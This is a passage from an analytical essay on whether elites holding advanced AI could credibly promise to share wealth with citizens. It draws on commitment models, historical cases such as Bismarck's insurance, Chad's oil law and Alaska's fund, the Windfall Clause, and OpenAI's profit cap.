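Here γ is the speed of adaptation, Δ is the size of the shock and ε is the smallest shock that would make revolt worthwhile. For a shock eight times that minimum, the paper estimates four to nine years. It takes the speed of adaptation from happiness surveys, and applying that speed to revolution is a guess. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, citizens could not wait for a device that took a decade to design and test.

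An AI system that could make an elite pay without the help of loyal human officials would need many of the same abilities as one that could police a population without them. If automated policing came first, the elite would not need a deal. Citizens would have the best chance of getting a binding promise while AI could enforce one but could not yet put down a revolt, though such a period may never occur.

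### The case for signing while the outcome is uncertain

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) offers a more hopeful view of timing. It argues that both sides can gain from an early deal if neither knows who will come out ahead.

The paper's main example is a deal between the United States and China. Each controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive lead and end up with 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Each side's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources, so going from 1 unit to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 10,000. At even odds, the gamble is worth the same to each side as 100 units for certain. Under an agreement to split the resources equally, each would get 5,000 units, fifty times that amount.

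An elite and its citizens do not start at even odds, so the more relevant part of the paper is its appendix, which covers cases where one side is more likely to win. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to make it indifferent between the deal and the gamble. At even odds, the surplus is 98 percent of the total. It falls to 60 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, and to 8.8 percent when that chance is 99 percent. The favored side would accept an equal split only if its chance of winning were below about 92 percent. At 99 percent, it would demand at least 91 percent of the total.

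In this model, the odds may move either way while the two sides wait, but the surplus still shrinks on average. If the two sides always split the surplus equally, the leader does better by holding out, because it gains more from a growing lead than it loses from the shrinking surplus. The weaker side can persuade the leader to sign now by offering it a larger share, which leaves both better off than if they had waited.

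Forethought suggests that the reasoning could extend beyond states to companies and other groups. Applying it to an elite and citizens requires some changes. In the threat-of-revolution model, people care only about their average income, not about risk, so the main source of gains in the Forethought example is missing. But the waste caused by taxation has a similar effect, because a small, certain tax wastes less than a small chance of a large one.

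Suppose AI will make revolt pointless after ten periods and a perfect device is available throughout. If the elite waits, it may have to sign a deal at a tax rate of one-third when a threat appears. That risk costs it as much as a permanent tax of 5.4 percent starting today. The chance of such a deal is worth as much to the citizens as a permanent tax of 3.6 percent. Any rate between the two would leave both sides better off than waiting. The argument for early deals therefore still holds even when one side has a large advantage, although the citizens get very little.

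However, the deal has a serious flaw because it does not bind the citizens. If a threat appeared five periods later, citizens receiving a 4.5 percent tax would still gain from revolution and could demand the full one-third. The elite would have paid early without securing peace. To make the early deal worthwhile, the device would have to stop the citizens from revolting as well as make the elite pay, and such a device would be hard to distinguish from repression. In Forethought's example both powers bind themselves, but a crowd cannot easily give up its ability to gather later.

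A short agreement doesn't avoid the problem either. Forethought considers deals that expire and come up for renewal, but warns that the new terms would reflect the balance of power at that time. In the worked example, if the citizens had no leverage left at renewal, even a 50 percent tax would have to last at least 21 periods to persuade them not to revolt today.

The argument applies better to people who do not yet know whether they will belong to the elite. Forethought compares early deals to choosing a society's rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing one's place in it. In his slides, Acemoglu rejects the idea that this kind of reasoning explains why institutions change, because people in real conflicts know which side they are on. AI may make that less true for a time. Hadshar points out that most of today's powerful people would lose out if one small group took control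 of AI. A company founder, a senior official or a wealthy investor who feared being left outside that group could treat a binding promise to share wealth as insurance. They would have to sign before the winner was known, because the winner would no longer need the insurance.

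## Have rulers shared wealth credibly without giving up power?

Rulers have tried to make promises to share wealth credible through insurance laws, ruling parties, constitutions and protected funds. The best test of these devices is whether rulers still kept their promises once they no longer gained from doing so.

### Bismarck's insurance

Otto von Bismarck, chancellor of the German Empire until 1890, gave workers sickness insurance in 1883, accident insurance in 1884 and old-age and disability pensions in 1889. Employers paid for the accident scheme. Workers paid two-thirds of the sickness contributions and half of the pension contributions, and employers paid the rest. Old-age pensions started at age 70, and the state added 50 marks a year to each old-age or disability pension.

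Bismarck openly used social insurance to give workers a reason for loyalty, having already banned socialist organisations and newspapers under a law of 1878. In 1881 he told the journalist Moritz Busch that a man who can look forward to a pension is more contented and easier to manage. In Acemoglu and Robinson's reading, workers could believe in the programme without democracy because their movement remained a constant threat.

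The insurance schemes outlasted both Bismarck and the monarchy. Bismarck fell from power in 1890 and the ban on socialist organisations lapsed that year, but later governments extended the insurance. However, his successors had much the same incentive to keep it, because the threat that had prompted it was still growing. The Social Democrats' share of the vote rose from about a fifth in 1890 to more than a third in 1912.

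Workers also had more formal power than they would in a pure case of the bargain. Every man over 25 could vote for the imperial parliament. Parliament could not appoint ministers, and landlords controlled much of the rural vote, which is why Acemoglu and Robinson do not count Germany as a democracy before 1919. But the government needed parliament's consent to repeal the insurance laws. Workers also held most of the seats on the boards of many local sickness funds, because they paid most of the contributions. The promise therefore rested partly on institutions that gave workers a say.

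Bismarck's insurance was also a modest promise. It protected workers against some of the worst risks of their lives, largely at their own expense, but income remained about as unequal as before. Acemoglu and Robinson cite estimates that the richest 5 percent of Germans received 28 percent of income in 1873–80 and 32 percent in 1901–10. Industrialisation may have pushed that share up, and it might have risen further without the insurance. Large-scale redistribution began only in the 1920s, under the democratic Weimar Republic.

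### Pensions under other autocrats

Many later autocrats also set up pensions. In *The Autocratic Welfare State*, Knutsen and Rasmussen (2017) studied 140 countries with data going back to the 1880s. They found that autocracies were no less likely than democracies to have old-age pension programmes, though the autocracies' programmes covered a narrower part of the population. They also found that autocracies with pensions were less likely to break down than those without.

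Knutsen and Rasmussen explain this pattern by treating pensions as a club good, a benefit that the provider can restrict to members. A dictator depends on the support of particular groups, such as soldiers, civil servants or workers in key industries. A pension programme turns the promise of future payments into a standing entitlement and limits it to those groups.

The design of early pension systems fits this account. Autocracies tended to choose social insurance, which ties benefits to a person's job and contributions and lets a government choose which occupations to cover. Their first programmes covered fewer people than those of democracies but paid more generous benefits.

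A pension also becomes harder to withdraw once people have planned their lives around it. People resent losing a benefit more than never getting it, so a cut can create opposition where there was none. This makes the promise somewhat credible even without courts to enforce it. But people still need some way to put pressure on the regime, and bargains that offer welfare in place of political rights tend to break down in military and highly repressive dictatorships.

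The link between pensions and regime survival is only limited evidence that rulers' promises are credible. A secure and well-organised regime may find it easier to run a pension system, so stability could partly explain the pensions. Even if pensions do keep dictators in power, this shows that dictators benefit from the promise, but not that they would go on paying groups they no longer needed.

### Land instead of payments

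A ruler can avoid some of the commitment problem by handing over property at once instead of promising payments over time. Acemoglu and Robinson point to South Korea, which redistributed half of its agricultural land under a 1949 reform, and Taiwan, which redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953. Both governments feared that communists would exploit rural unrest, and Taiwan's governor, Ch'en Ch'eng, gave this as the reason for acting. Neither country became a democracy until decades later.

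A version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model with economic growth shows why a single transfer might be enough to stop inequality from growing. People can increase their wealth only by making an investment with a fixed cost, which the rich can afford but the poor cannot. Inequality therefore keeps growing, and revolution becomes more attractive each year. If the elite faces a threat while the gap is still small, however, it can make a transfer that lets the poor start investing. The incomes of rich and poor then grow at the same rate. Revolution never becomes more attractive relative to peace, so the elite can respond to any later threat with another temporary transfer, without extending the vote.

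Acemoglu and Robinson place Indonesia after 1965 in a related category. Its government responded to communist strength in the countryside with public spending and mass education. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.41 in the 1970s to 0.30 in the 1980s.

This is the most encouraging evidence that a substitute for the vote could work, since large groups of ordinary people received something valuable and kept it under authoritarian rule. But Taiwan's rulers had an unusual advantage, because they had recently arrived from mainland China and owned little of the land they gave away, so local landlords bore the loss. And although the farmers now owned their land, the government still took back part of their gain by making them trade rice for fertiliser at prices that favoured the state.

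The growth model also depends on the poor being able to get richer through their own investment. If AI made most people's skills worth little, spending a transfer on education would no longer make them richer, and they would need income-producing assets or continuing payments.

### How rulers bind themselves to their supporters

Dictators have been more successful at making promises to the people who keep them in power. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models a leader who needs captains to fight rivals for the throne. The captains fight now in return for a share of the revenue later. Once the leader has won, he may not need them until another challenger appears, so he is tempted to stop paying.

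How much a leader can credibly promise his captains depends on how they can respond if he cheats them. If each captain deals with the leader alone and knows nothing about the others, only the captain he cheats will desert him. The leader can then save money by quietly cheating a few. If the captains meet regularly at a court, they can all learn of the offence and refuse to fight for him next time. Myerson calls this a weak court. A strong court can bring the leader down at once, because everyone can see that he has lost his support, and a challenger will take advantage.

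In Myerson's numerical example, the leader collects revenue of 90 per year. Challengers arrive every five years on average with 30 captains of their own, and each battle costs a captain 5. The leader does best to recruit 30 captains and has to pay each 2.5 per year to make the fighting worthwhile, for a total of 75, or 83 percent of his revenue.

After a victory, a leader who keeps paying his captains can expect future income with a present value of 100. If he paid nobody and kept everything until the next challenger arrived, he could expect 360. A weak court therefore cannot make him pay, because he would be far better off cheating even if he lost every captain at the next battle. Captains foresee this and refuse to join him. Under a strong court, cheating would be worth nothing to him, so the captains can trust him. Myerson concludes that an ambitious leader should want a court that can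 remove him, because he could not recruit an army without one.

The weak court, like a promise backed only by the fear of a later revolt, can make a leader share less when challengers come less often. With evenly matched forces and the same discount rate of 5 percent, it could make him pay out at most 40 percent of his revenue if challengers came every five years, and at most about 14 percent if they came every fifty.

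Magaloni (2008) argues in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* that legislatures and courts do not restrain a dictator who appoints their members, since they will serve whoever chose them. A dictator can make a more believable promise by letting a political party control appointments. Ambitious people then have a reason to build careers inside the party instead of plotting against him, because he can no longer shut them out on a whim.

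Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, add that secrecy makes these bargains fragile, because a dictator's allies often cannot tell whether he is cheating them and may rebel by mistake. Regular meetings of a party or council give them better information. But Boix and Svolik argue that such institutions stop working or collapse if the dictator becomes too strong for his allies to plausibly rebel, even if the formal rules stay the same.

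Meng similarly concludes in *Accessing the State* that an institution constrains a leader only if it gives other members of the elite real access to the state, so that they control resources and could challenge him. A council that meets and votes but controls no resources does not protect its members.

These bargains between a dictator and his supporters are credible because he gives up some power. He remains in his position, but his supporters gain control over appointments, money or whether he stays in office. The elite as a whole can keep its power because the leader gives up his share only to other members. This does not give the elite a way to make credible promises to people outside it.

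### Could ordinary citizens rely on the same protection?

Myerson describes the basic agreement behind a state as one between a leader and his active supporters rather than the population. Whose complaints count depends on the supporters' shared expectations. If they regard some group as outsiders, the leader can cheat that group without losing their trust, so its members have no protected claim on him.

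By the same reasoning, a leader's promise to citizens could become credible if the leader's supporters came to treat breaking it as a sign that they would be cheated too. Myerson suggests that constitutions gain force in this way, particularly when a leader has sworn loyalty to one while building a following. English common law began to develop around 1160, when Henry II needed to assure former supporters of both sides in a civil war that he would treat them equally. Its protections later reached much more of the population, but a king who ignored them still risked losing the trust of powerful people.

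An elite could therefore make a promise to citizens binding if enough of its own members would punish a leader who broke it. But those members would have to care about the promise even when it cost them money. A general may see a leader's attack on the constitution as a danger to himself, but he has much less reason to object if the leader cuts payments to the public and shares the savings with his generals.

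Myerson notes that states from ancient Greece to modern Europe extended political rights when war forced them to win the loyalty of larger armies. People without political power could not count on a reward, so they had little reason to make sacrifices for the regime. Automated armies would weaken this pressure to share power. If AI systems could also do the work of the captains who keep a leader in power, even his promises to them would lose their main guarantee.

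Replacing one ruler with a group of equals might not help outsiders. In Myerson's example, the ruling group shrinks from 30 to 18 when he assumes that the captains share all revenue equally among themselves. A monarch can recruit another captain for the lowest wage the captain will accept, but an oligarchy must give each new member a full share, so its members prefer a smaller group even though this makes them weaker against rivals.

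### The Crown's promise after 1688

Seventeenth-century English kings had trouble borrowing because they could break their word. In 1672 Charles II suspended payments on much of his debt to bankers. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 solved this problem by changing who controlled the rules, since the same rule has different effects depending on whether the ruler can easily revise it.

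After 1688 the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and Parliament gained more control over how the government spent the revenue. Kings could no longer suspend laws by decree, and soon lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Many of the government's lenders were represented in Parliament or had allies there. Parliament had also just helped replace a king, so William III had reason to believe it might act against him too.

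Lenders responded by lending more and, over time, at lower rates. North and Weingast report that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The government paid 14 percent interest on long-term loans in the early 1690s, about half that by the end of the decade and 3 percent by the 1730s, even as it fought expensive wars and borrowed more than ever. *The Paradox of Power*, an essay by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, notes that credible repayment was only part of the explanation, since secure property rights also helped the economy to grow. It adds that the Crown became better able to win wars because it had accepted limits on its own power.

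A ruler can therefore gain by accepting limits, which is encouraging for commitment in general. But this case is poor evidence that a ruler can make a promise credible while keeping all of his power, because William got the money by accepting a Parliament that could refuse him more.

The promise also benefited a narrow group. In their abstract, North and Weingast say the winners wanted secure property rights, protection of their wealth and an end to confiscatory government. Only a small minority could vote for Parliament. Much of the money that paid the lenders came from duties on everyday goods such as beer and salt, so ordinary people helped pay for a promise made to the wealthy. The reforms that redistributed income toward the poor came almost two centuries later, after Parliament had given many working men the vote.

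### Chad's oil law

In the 1990s Chad, one of the world's poorest countries, had oil but no way to export it. A consortium led by Exxon planned a pipeline through Cameroon to the coast, but wanted the World Bank involved before risking its money. The Bank worried that President Idriss Déby's government would waste or steal the proceeds. It made its support conditional on a law committing the oil money to reducing poverty, and Chad passed the law in 1999.

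The World Bank was meant to be a third-party enforcer, which the basic bargain between an elite and its citizens lacks.

Chad's law set aside 10 percent of oil royalties and dividends for a Future Generations Fund. Of the remainder, 80 percent was to go to priorities such as health, education and rural development, 15 percent to the general budget and 5 percent to the region that produced the oil. The companies paid the money into an account in London, and an oversight committee that included members from outside the government had to approve spending. The World Bank also appointed an international advisory group in February 2001, according to its Inspection Panel. The Bank could stop lending if Chad broke the deal.

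There were warnings early on. Around 2000 the government spent part of a bonus from the oil companies on weapons. The law did not prevent this because it did not cover bonuses. It also did not cover taxes on the companies' profits, which became a large source of revenue when oil prices rose. According to *Chad Cameroon pipeline corruption and double standards* (2004), by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the World Bank, oil began to flow in June 2003 and Chad received its first revenues in July 2004. The advisory group visited two months before the money arrived and judged that Chad could not manage it properly.

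By 2005 oil sold for about three times what it had in 1999, so the promise now tied up far more money. Déby also faced armed rebels and wanted to spend more on his army. At the end of December, Chad's parliament rewrote the law to abolish the Future Generations Fund, add security to the list of priorities and let the government spend a larger share freely.

The Bank used its power on 6 January, when it withheld new loans and grants and suspended payments of about $124 million, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006). It also froze the account in London. In April rebels attacked the capital, and Déby threatened to shut off the oil. The Bank lifted its suspension that month.

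In July Chad and the Bank signed a new agreement, under which Chad promised to spend 70 percent of its revenues on programmes to reduce poverty. GlobalCapital's *No oil on troubled waters* reports that campaign groups said the agreement did nothing to undo the damage. The Future Generations Fund was still gone, and arms spending could still count as a priority. In 2008 Chad repaid its remaining loans for the project early, and the Bank withdrew.

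Climate Diplomacy's *Lessons from an Evaluation of the Chad-Cameroon Oil Development and Pipeline Program* reports that the World Bank's own evaluators found the main project well built and financially successful. They also found that the programme did not achieve its aims of reducing poverty and improving government in Chad.

The World Bank had the most leverage over Chad before the pipeline was built, when Chad needed its approval to attract investors. Once the oil was flowing, the government had an income that did not depend on the Bank, so the threat to stop lending mattered less each year. A wealth-sharing deal with an AI company could have the same problem if outsiders' leverage came from controlling something the company needed only while building its systems.

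When the Bank's pressure failed, the citizens had no way to apply their own. They had no fair election in which to vote out Déby, who held power for thirty years. Armed groups did threaten him, but this gave him a reason to buy weapons rather than share the money more widely.

### Alaska's fund and its dividend

Alaska has kept a promise to share oil wealth for much longer. It is a democracy, so it does not show what a ruler can promise while keeping power from citizens. But it allows an unusually clear comparison of two levels of legal protection, because the state constitution protects the fund and only an ordinary law protects the payments.

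Alaska's voters approved a constitutional amendment creating the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976, when the state was about to receive large oil revenues. The amendment requires the state to save at least a quarter of its oil royalties and certain other mineral revenues in the fund. The government can invest the principal but cannot spend it. Changing this rule would require approval by two-thirds of each house of the legislature and then by a majority of voters.

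The amendment sends the fund's income to the state's general budget unless the law provides otherwise, and it does not mention a dividend. The legislature created the dividend by statute, and since 1982 almost every resident, including children, has been able to claim an equal payment each year. A formula linked the payments to the fund's average income over five years. Governor Jay Hammond, who championed the programme, hoped that people who received a cheque each year would defend the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it.

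For more than thirty years, Alaska followed a set formula for paying residents a yearly dividend from its Permanent Fund, and in 2015 each resident received $2,072. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government.

Then a fall in oil prices left Alaska with a deficit of more than $3 billion. The state had no income tax or general sales tax, so it had few easy ways to replace the money. In June 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money the legislature had set aside for dividends. Residents received $1,022 each instead of roughly $2,050.

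State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the law already required the state to transfer the money without yearly approval from the legislature or the governor. In 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State*. Alaska's constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue permanently for one purpose. The 1976 amendment made an exception for payments into the fund, but the court held that the exception did not cover payments out of it. The dividend therefore needs an annual appropriation, which the governor can veto, and it competes for money with schools, roads and all other state spending.

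Since then the formula has stayed in the statute, but legislators have set the payment each year through political bargaining. A 2018 law limits how much the state can draw from the fund each year, and both the dividend and public services depend on that draw. The dividend was $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, when the formula would have given each resident more than $3,500.

The principal remained intact through the same crisis. Politicians who needed money took it from the part they could access with an ordinary vote or a veto. An elite that offered citizens shares in an AI wealth fund could therefore keep its promise to preserve the fund while paying them very little from it.

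Alaskans could contest the dividend through elections. Walker abandoned his campaign for a second term in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore full dividends and repay what residents had lost. The legislature refused to provide the money. Some voters preferred smaller dividends to new taxes or cuts in services, and elected representatives had to choose among the three. If citizens had been promised a share of the wealth but had no vote, the elite could make the same choice for its own benefit.

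Voters also directly protect the principal of Alaska's Permanent Fund, because the state constitution bars spending it and can't be amended without their approval. The strongest part of Alaska's promise therefore depends on political power that citizens would not have under a substitute for democracy.

### Promises that were cheap to keep

Rulers choose what to promise, and they are more likely to promise what they expect to be able to afford, so these cases are not a random sample. German workers paid for much of their own insurance, and the land that Taiwan's government gave away belonged to other people. Pensions for soldiers and civil servants bought support that dictators wanted anyway. Such promises may have lasted because nobody had much reason to break them.

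The difference in cost could be very large. In the worked example from earlier sections, the permanent tax needed to prevent a revolt rises from about 2 percent to one-third as the revolt cost falls from 54 to 45 percent. A long record of keeping cheaper promises would be weak evidence that an elite would keep the expensive one.

Commitment devices can also look worse than they are if they are used mainly where governments are distrusted. The World Bank demanded unusual safeguards in Chad because it already distrusted the government, so the safeguards faced a harder test than they would have in a well-run state. Their failure shows that an outside lender can lose its leverage, but not how often such arrangements would fail elsewhere.

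The worked example requires a risk of failure of no more than about 1.4 percent per period. If each period is a year and the risk is constant, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 212 years without a failure. Bismarck's insurance had lasted 35 years when the German monarchy fell, which is consistent with an annual risk as high as about 8 percent. Alaska paid dividends according to the formula for more than three decades before the governor's veto in 2016. Researchers could combine the records of many similar devices, but only if the rulers had faced similar temptations.

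## Can AI companies bind themselves to share their profits?

OpenAI and the founders of Anthropic have promised to use much of the wealth they create to benefit other people. The value of such a promise depends on who can change it. A public pledge can be dropped with only some embarrassment. A promise in a company's charter has legal force, but insiders with enough votes can amend the charter. A contract with an outside party is harder to escape, because the company needs that party's consent to change the terms and the party can sue if the company breaks them. The contract therefore comes closest to a commitment device, provided the company does not control the court.

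### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a proposed contract in which an AI firm agrees in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) set out the idea in *The Windfall Clause*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which OpenAI helped to fund.

What a firm owes depends on its yearly profits before tax, measured against the output of the whole world economy. The rate rises in steps, like the brackets of an income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offer this schedule as an illustration:

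| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Share of that slice the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now about $120 trillion, so payments would begin at annual profits of about $120 billion, and the 20 percent rate would begin at $1.2 trillion.

In the report's example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion, which is $24.12 billion, and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion, which is $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, just under 10 percent of its profits.

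This sum is small for a substitute for democracy, though it would be huge for a charity. Divided equally among ten billion people, it would come to about $49 each per year. In the worked example from earlier sections, the elite had to promise a permanent one-third tax on all income. Under this schedule, a firm would give away a third of its profits only if those profits equaled about 19 percent of world output.

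The amount owed under the schedule also depends heavily on how many firms share the windfall. A single firm with profits of 4.5 percent of world output would give away about 16 percent of them. If five equal firms earned the same total, each would stay below the threshold of 1 percent of world output, and together they would give away less than 1 percent of their profits, even if the same elite owned all five.

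The money would go to a distributor, an organisation that signs the contract with the company and then spends the funds or passes them on. O'Keefe and colleagues leave its design open. In one sketch, the managers of a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would make grants to projects that improve welfare around the world. They also suggest that the public could elect some or all of the people who decide how to spend the money, which would give people a vote over the fund but not over the company.

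O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause shares the profits from advanced AI but not control of it. Even if the firm paid in stock, the stock would carry no votes. An elite hoping to keep its power would welcome this. But the citizens it rules would have no special claim on a fund for all humanity, so they would have little reason to accept the clause in place of the vote, even though it might do a great deal of good.

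Managers might also gain at everyone else's expense. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues that the clause would mainly benefit AI firms' managers and concentrate power more than ordinary corporate governance would. This could easily happen if managers could influence which causes received the money, and O'Keefe and colleagues list this influence as one way to persuade firms to sign.

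### Why a company could lawfully sign

The directors of an American company must act in its interests, so shareholders might object to a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues answer this objection mainly with Delaware law, since more major American corporations are registered in Delaware than in any other state. Delaware courts allow corporate gifts of a reasonable size, and they use the federal limit on tax deductions for such gifts, 10 percent of a company's taxable income, as a guide.

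A payment under the clause could exceed that limit. But courts judge business decisions by what directors could expect when they made them, and most firms that signed would never pay anything. Suppose a firm in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onward. Discounting future payments at 10 percent a year, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost of signing at about $649 million, around 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

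They compare the clause to stock options. Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, a large block of options in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. This would have been absurd pay for the head of such a small company, but the options were worth far less when Facebook granted them.

By the same reasoning, the clause becomes harder to justify as the windfall gets closer. If the firm had an even chance of the same profits and the first payment were ten years away, the expected cost would be about $850 billion. Directors could hardly present that as ordinary corporate generosity. Companies can therefore sign most easily while a windfall still seems far-fetched, and O'Keefe and colleagues call their project time-sensitive.

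A clause signed early would be fairly safe from challenge by the firm's own shareholders. They would have about three years from signing to sue, because Delaware courts do not treat each later payment under a disputed contract as a new wrong.

### Who could sue, and for what

If the firm refused to pay, the distributor could sue. Members of the public probably could not, unless the contract gave them that right. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest letting some or all individuals challenge how the distributor manages the money, but this would not help if the distributor chose not to sue the firm. The firm and the distributor could also normally agree to change the contract, so a firm with friends among the distributor's managers might find it easier to negotiate a weaker clause than to break the original.

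The 2020 report covers several ways a firm might try to avoid paying. It could move profits to a subsidiary, so the clause should count the profits of the whole corporate group. It could distribute the money to shareholders first, but a company cannot lawfully pay dividends out of money it needs to meet its debts. It could sell its most valuable AI systems to a company that had not signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the sale price would count as profit, so a sale at full value would not help the firm's shareholders.

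John Bridge, who wrote *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* as a law student, is much less confident. He examined what an English court could do if a firm broke the contract. The usual remedy is damages, a payment meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the firm had kept its word. If the windfall had not yet happened, the court would have to estimate the chance that it would. If the judge considered it "remote speculation", the distributor would recover nothing for it.

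The court could instead order the firm to carry out the contract, a remedy called specific performance. But English courts generally refuse this if damages would be adequate, and they may well find damages adequate when the promise is to pay money. They also refuse if the injured party gave nothing in return for the promise, or if the order would make the firm break a contract with someone who had dealt with it in good faith.

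This last exception makes a sale more dangerous than the 2020 report suggests. In Bridge's example, a large shareholder privately believes that one of the firm's business units has an 80 percent chance of soon triggering the clause. The shareholder gets the firm to sell the unit to another company for shares in the buyer, and the firm gives these shares to its shareholders. The shareholders still own part of any future windfall, but the company that would earn it never signed the clause. To undo the sale, the distributor would have to prove that the unit was worth enough to trigger the clause and that both seller and buyer had acted in bad faith.

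Courts' protection of innocent third parties therefore both helps and hurts the distributor. O'Keefe and colleagues rely on it to argue that a Delaware court would not let shareholders block payments the firm had promised to a distributor. In Bridge's example, courts would instead protect whoever bought the AI system.

Bridge does not expect judges to be sceptical of profits that a firm has already earned, so the promise is legally weakest before the windfall arrives. But a firm that owed the money would still have reason to fight in court. In the $5 trillion example, even a 5 percent chance of escaping payment would be worth about $24 billion a year, far more than a lawsuit would cost.

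One repair proposed in Bridge's post, which Bridge credits to feedback from O'Keefe, is for the contract to state that both parties regard a windfall as a realistic possibility, so that the firm could not later tell a court otherwise. Bridge thinks an English court would more likely than not reject this as a penalty, because the firm could have to pay billions for breaking a contract under which it would probably never have owed anything. Bridge also suggests leaving the size of damages to a panel of experts, though the firm would press for experts who doubted that AI would advance quickly.

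A more promising fix is to pledge shares instead of money. English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over shares that the injured party could not buy elsewhere. The 2020 report also considers having the firm issue shares to a nonprofit once its profits pass a threshold. The state could hold such shares too, and *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) describes one possible case.

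A company could also move its headquarters and assets to a country whose courts would not enforce the contract. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend choosing courts with wide reach and reliable enforcement. They also suggest giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the firm in court, which might matter if AI agents were finding ways to route profits around the contract. But they concede that a firm earning more than 1 percent of world output would be among the most powerful organisations on Earth and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper, says that the clause probably cannot by itself deal with a firm that deliberately ignores its legal commitments.

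The clause could still bind a rich company that did not control the state. If one elite controlled both the company and the state, Acemoglu's objection to contracts with rulers would apply.

### Would firms join, and would they stay?

Firms might accept the clause to protect themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to an existing model of a race to build transformative AI. Each firm chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing. Safety slows development, so a firm's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins.

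Three more quantities describe the firms' choices:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | enmity: how bad a rival's victory is, where 0 is as good as winning and 1 is as bad as a disaster |
| p | the share of the prize that the winner has pledged to give away |
| d | how bad it is for the money to go to the chosen causes, on the same scale as e |

Under the clause, a winner with safety s can expect (1 − pd)s. The clause also makes losing less painful, because part of the prize goes to causes that every firm values to some extent. The firms therefore act as if their enmity had fallen to

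e(1 − p)/(1 − pd)

When the firms know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the next firm divided by this enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. If d is 0.4, a pledge of about 71 percent of the prize lowers the effective enmity to 0.2, and the leader chooses complete safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.71, even though it gives away most of what it wins.

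Firms can also gain by signing before anyone knows who is ahead. In the paper's standard case, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, both benefit from pledging the whole prize if d is at most about 0.4. Fiercer competition makes them more willing to sign because they have more to fear from a disaster. The clause takes effect only if every competitor joins, so no firm has to give up profits while a rival stays out.

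Bova and colleagues conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learned each other's capabilities, but their model supports this less strongly than it may seem. A leader whose lead is at least as large as e would be completely safe without a clause, and so would prefer not to have one. Under the paper's assumptions, this happens about 56 percent of the time in the standard case. With five firms, it happens about 24 percent of the time, because the leader is usually less far ahead.

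A bigger difficulty arises after the race, a period the model doesn't cover. In the example with a lead of 0.2, the winner values its prize at 0.71 if it keeps the pledge and at 1 if it breaks it. The danger of disaster has passed, so the winner no longer gets anything in return for sharing. Bova and colleagues recognise that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They note that firms have good reason to look for credible ways to commit, but their model is built on the assumption that firms find one.

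The winner is thus in the same position as an elite after protests have ended. Citizens also play little part in the model, since firms sign because they fear a disaster and each other. Citizens might benefit if rival firms could bind one another to the clause, but they would depend on those firms to insist on payment.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI put a similar idea into practice before the 2020 report appeared. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It needed billions of dollars for computing power, so in March 2019 it created a company in which investors and employees could earn limited returns. OpenAI (2019) capped returns for first-round investors at 100 times their investment, so someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Anything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit.

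The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and only directors without a financial stake could vote on payments to investors and employees. Investors also signed agreements accepting that the mission came before their returns. But these agreements were between OpenAI and the people whose profits the cap limited, so the public had no contract to enforce. OpenAI also warned in the announcement, "we may update our implementation as the world changes."

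OpenAI loosened the cap before removing it. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that a rule change would raise the cap by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times an investment would exceed 9,000 times after 25 years.

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring ended the capped returns. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original restructuring plan, the nonprofit previously held about 2 percent of the equity and a right to all profits above the caps. It gave up that right and received 26 percent of the company. *Built to benefit everyone*, the announcement by OpenAI's board chair, Taylor, valued the stake at about $130 billion. The Foundation will receive more shares if the company's valuation reaches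 a certain milestone.

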